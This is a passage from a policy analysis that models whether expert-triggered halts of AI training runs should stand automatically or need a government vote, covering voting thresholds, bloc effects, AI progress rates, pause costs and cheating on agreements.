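The "bar" is the value that *C* must exceed for a vote to beat an automatic halt. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their initial values.

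| Input changed | Bar under ratification | Bar under override |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40*M* | 0.37*M* |
| *p* from 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.04*M* to 1.54*M* | 0.03*M* to 1.43*M* |
| *f* from 0.3 to 0.01 | 0.13*M* to 4.0*M* | 0.12*M* to 3.7*M* |
| *a* from 0.95 to 0.5 | 0.16*M* to 0.88*M* | 0.09*M* to 0.93*M* |
| *b* from 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.27*M* to 0.80*M* | 0.25*M* to 0.74*M* |
| *h* from 0 to 0.5 | 0.33*M* to 1.0*M* | No effect |
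| *k* from 0 to 0.5 | No effect | 0.33*M* to 0.67*M* |
| *s* from 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.22*M* to 0.44*M* | 0.21*M* to 0.41*M* |

The chance that a run is dangerous (*p*) and the false-alarm rate matter most. Together with the chance that the tests catch a dangerous run (*s*), they determine what share of findings are true. If dangerous runs are rare or the tests are poor, most findings are false alarms and a second opinion is worth having, but if the experts are nearly always right, a vote mostly adds mistakes. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and a narrower range for *p* would make it look less important.

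The detection rate has little effect on the bar because a missed danger never reaches a vote. But it greatly affects the total loss, since at *s* = 0.5 half of all dangerous runs continue whatever the politicians do.

Both error rates may be getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Pachocki proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but noted that this one does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. A trigger based on this measure alone could miss a danger that first appeared during reinforcement learning.

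### Vote thresholds and blocs

The voting rule affects *a* and *b*. Suppose a council has 35 members, like the IAEA's Board, and each independently has a 60% chance of voting for a finding. The finding gets a majority of all members (18 votes) about 89% of the time, two thirds (24 votes) only 19.5% of the time, and three quarters (27 votes) about 3% of the time. Raising the requirement from a majority to two thirds therefore makes approval unlikely, even if members' views stay the same.

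This is because the total is rarely far from its average of 21 when so many members decide separately. Eighteen is well below that average, and 24 is above it.

But governments seldom decide separately. Allies consult one another, and smaller states may follow a large one that trades with them or protects them. Suppose the 35 members form blocs of 15, 12 and 8, and each bloc votes together, with a 60% chance of voting yes. Any two blocs make a majority, and at least two vote yes about 65% of the time. A two-thirds vote requires the two largest blocs, which both vote yes 36% of the time. Blocs make the majority less reliable and the two-thirds vote easier to reach because the council has, in effect, only three voters.

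Blocs also make the council worse at telling true findings from false ones. Suppose each member, or each bloc, has a 60% chance of supporting a true finding and a 40% chance of supporting a false one. The table shows the results under ratification, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Council of 35 | Upholds a true finding | Upholds a false finding | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent members, majority | 89% | 11% | 0.18*M* |
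| Independent members, two thirds | 20% | Under 0.1% | 0.82*M* |
| Three blocs, majority | 65% | 35% | 0.59*M* |
| Three blocs, two thirds | 36% | 16% | 0.78*M* |

In the first row, 35 mediocre judges together perform as well as one good judge, because their separate errors tend to cancel out. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. The theorem fails when members share their errors, and they would share many if they all relied on the same briefing or the same company's account of its model.

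A two-thirds rule has the opposite effect under override, because two-thirds of members must vote against a finding to reject it. With independent members, more than 99% of true findings would survive, but so would about 80% of false ones. Governments should therefore decide whether a finding stands by default before they debate the threshold.

### How far AI moves during a vote

The chance of harm during the wait depends on how fast AI is advancing. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 1.6 points in a six-week wait and by about 17 in 454 days, the time the IAEA's Board took to refer Iran in 2026. During those 454 days the best score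 rose by at least 15 points, from 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The latest figures are higher. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. That is 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5, which came out five months earlier, or a gain of about 27 points a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, especially as Claude Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way.

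No one knows how long the faster pace will last, either. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later, which would explain its faster progress without AI helping to develop itself. The pace could then level off, but it could keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development.

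Governments can allow for the wait by setting the trigger lower. Suppose danger began at 180 points. If models gained 14 points a year, a council that needed six weeks to act would need a trigger at about 178, and one that needed 454 days would need it at about 163, a level that today's best models have already passed. At 27 points a year, the slower council would need it at about 146. But a lower trigger catches many models that are still safe, so slow politics would raise the false-alarm rate even if the experts' tests were no less accurate.

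Index points are a rough guide to danger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can gain many points without reaching a dangerous capability, and another could reach one after a small gain.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the danger using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AI advances in 18 months from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Gan assumes that three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months.

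With the hazard averaged within each part of this scenario, a six-week wait during the first 15 months carries about a 3% chance of catastrophe, and one during the last three months carries about a 38% chance. If *h* took those values, the bar for ratification would rise from 0.37*M* to 0.84*M*. A council could therefore take six weeks over an early finding at modest risk, then find the same procedure far too slow a year later. The scenario rests on judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern depends only on danger growing with capability and progress speeding up.

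### What a needless halt might cost

The best-documented pauses so far are short, voluntary ones by companies, such as OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026. They show that a developer can survive a brief halt when it chooses the timing, but they provide little evidence about the losses from a compulsory or long halt.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates one part of the cost of delay, the value of AI services that customers would lose. Under the least costly policy that meets Gan's limits on risk and delay, a developer spends the first 7.5 months entirely on safety research, then resumes development with more of its chips assigned to safety. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, but 52% over the first two. Under a stricter version, designed in case safety research is less productive, customers would lose 13% over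 five years and all of it over the first two.

The five-year losses look small because most of the value comes late, when models are better and chips more plentiful. A government facing an election in two years could reasonably see a much larger loss than one planning for five. Both policies also take computing power away from customers. If a halt stopped training but left existing services running, customers would lose less at first, though they would still wait longer for better models.

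Lost growth could matter more. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. If AI would add two percentage points a year, a needless one-month halt would leave the economy about 0.2% smaller than it would have been, and a needless five-year halt about 9% smaller. *C* could therefore be below the bar for a thirty-day pause and above it for a ban lasting years, even if the experts made the same finding in both cases.

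If *M* is the death of everyone, almost any temporary halt does little harm by comparison. Suppose a needless halt does 1% as much harm as the danger it was meant to prevent. With the other inputs at their first values, ratification is then better than an automatic halt only if fewer than about 0.3% of training runs are dangerous, which would mean that at most about one finding in 40 is true. Those who want a vote on short halts must therefore argue that real dangers are very rare, that the experts raise many more false alarms than assumed here, or that the dangers are much less severe than extinction. The last is plausible for some triggers, such as a model that helps criminals carry out cyberattacks, which could do great damage but from which a country would recover.

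### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a timely halt prevents the whole loss, but a halt may prevent only part of it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month period, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A halt that prevents four fifths of the loss lowers the threshold for ratification from 0.4*M* to 0.32*M*. In Gan's model, a pause late in the period can increase the danger, because the existing AI system is already dangerous and people keep using it. If safety research achieves nothing, any pause increases the danger.

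One country may bear most of the burden of a halt that protects all nine. Suppose *C* is 0.1*M* for the nine states together, which is below the bar of 0.4 and so favours an automatic halt. If the company's home state bears 80% of the burden and one ninth of the danger, its own ratio of *C* to *M* is 0.72, which is above the bar. For each of the others, the ratio is about 0.02. The home state would want ratification and the other eight an automatic halt, even if all nine agreed on every probability. Part of the home state's burden could be the loss of its lead over a rival. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

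A state could vote for a halt and secretly continue training. The others would have to discover this and respond before the cheater caught up with the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time available for this shrinks as a pause goes on, even if both sides obey at first, because chips keep accumulating. A country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

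Gan finds that both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating as long as this catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which it is for the first 18.9 months of the pause. The example assumes that a country can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating. If it first had to hold a vote that took two months, the catch-up time would have to be at least 8.9 months, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile for the two countries within its first year. An agreement that requires a vote to start a halt could avoid this by letting members respond to proven cheating without a second vote.

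An expected-loss calculation counts a disaster as one large loss among many, which makes sense only if the world can recover and try again. Under ratification, each true finding has a 24% chance of not leading to a halt, so the chance of at least one such failure over three true findings is 56%. Under override, the chance over three true findings is 49%, or 14% with inertia. If a single failure would be final, governments should care more about these three-finding figures than about the average loss per decision.

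A needless halt can do permanent damage too, if a less careful rival takes the lead and keeps it. In Gan's scenario, a country with a six-month lead that stops alone stays ahead for about a year, because its rival learns less from it as the gap closes. A mistaken thirty-day halt would use up about a twelfth of that time, and one that took a year to lift would use all of it.
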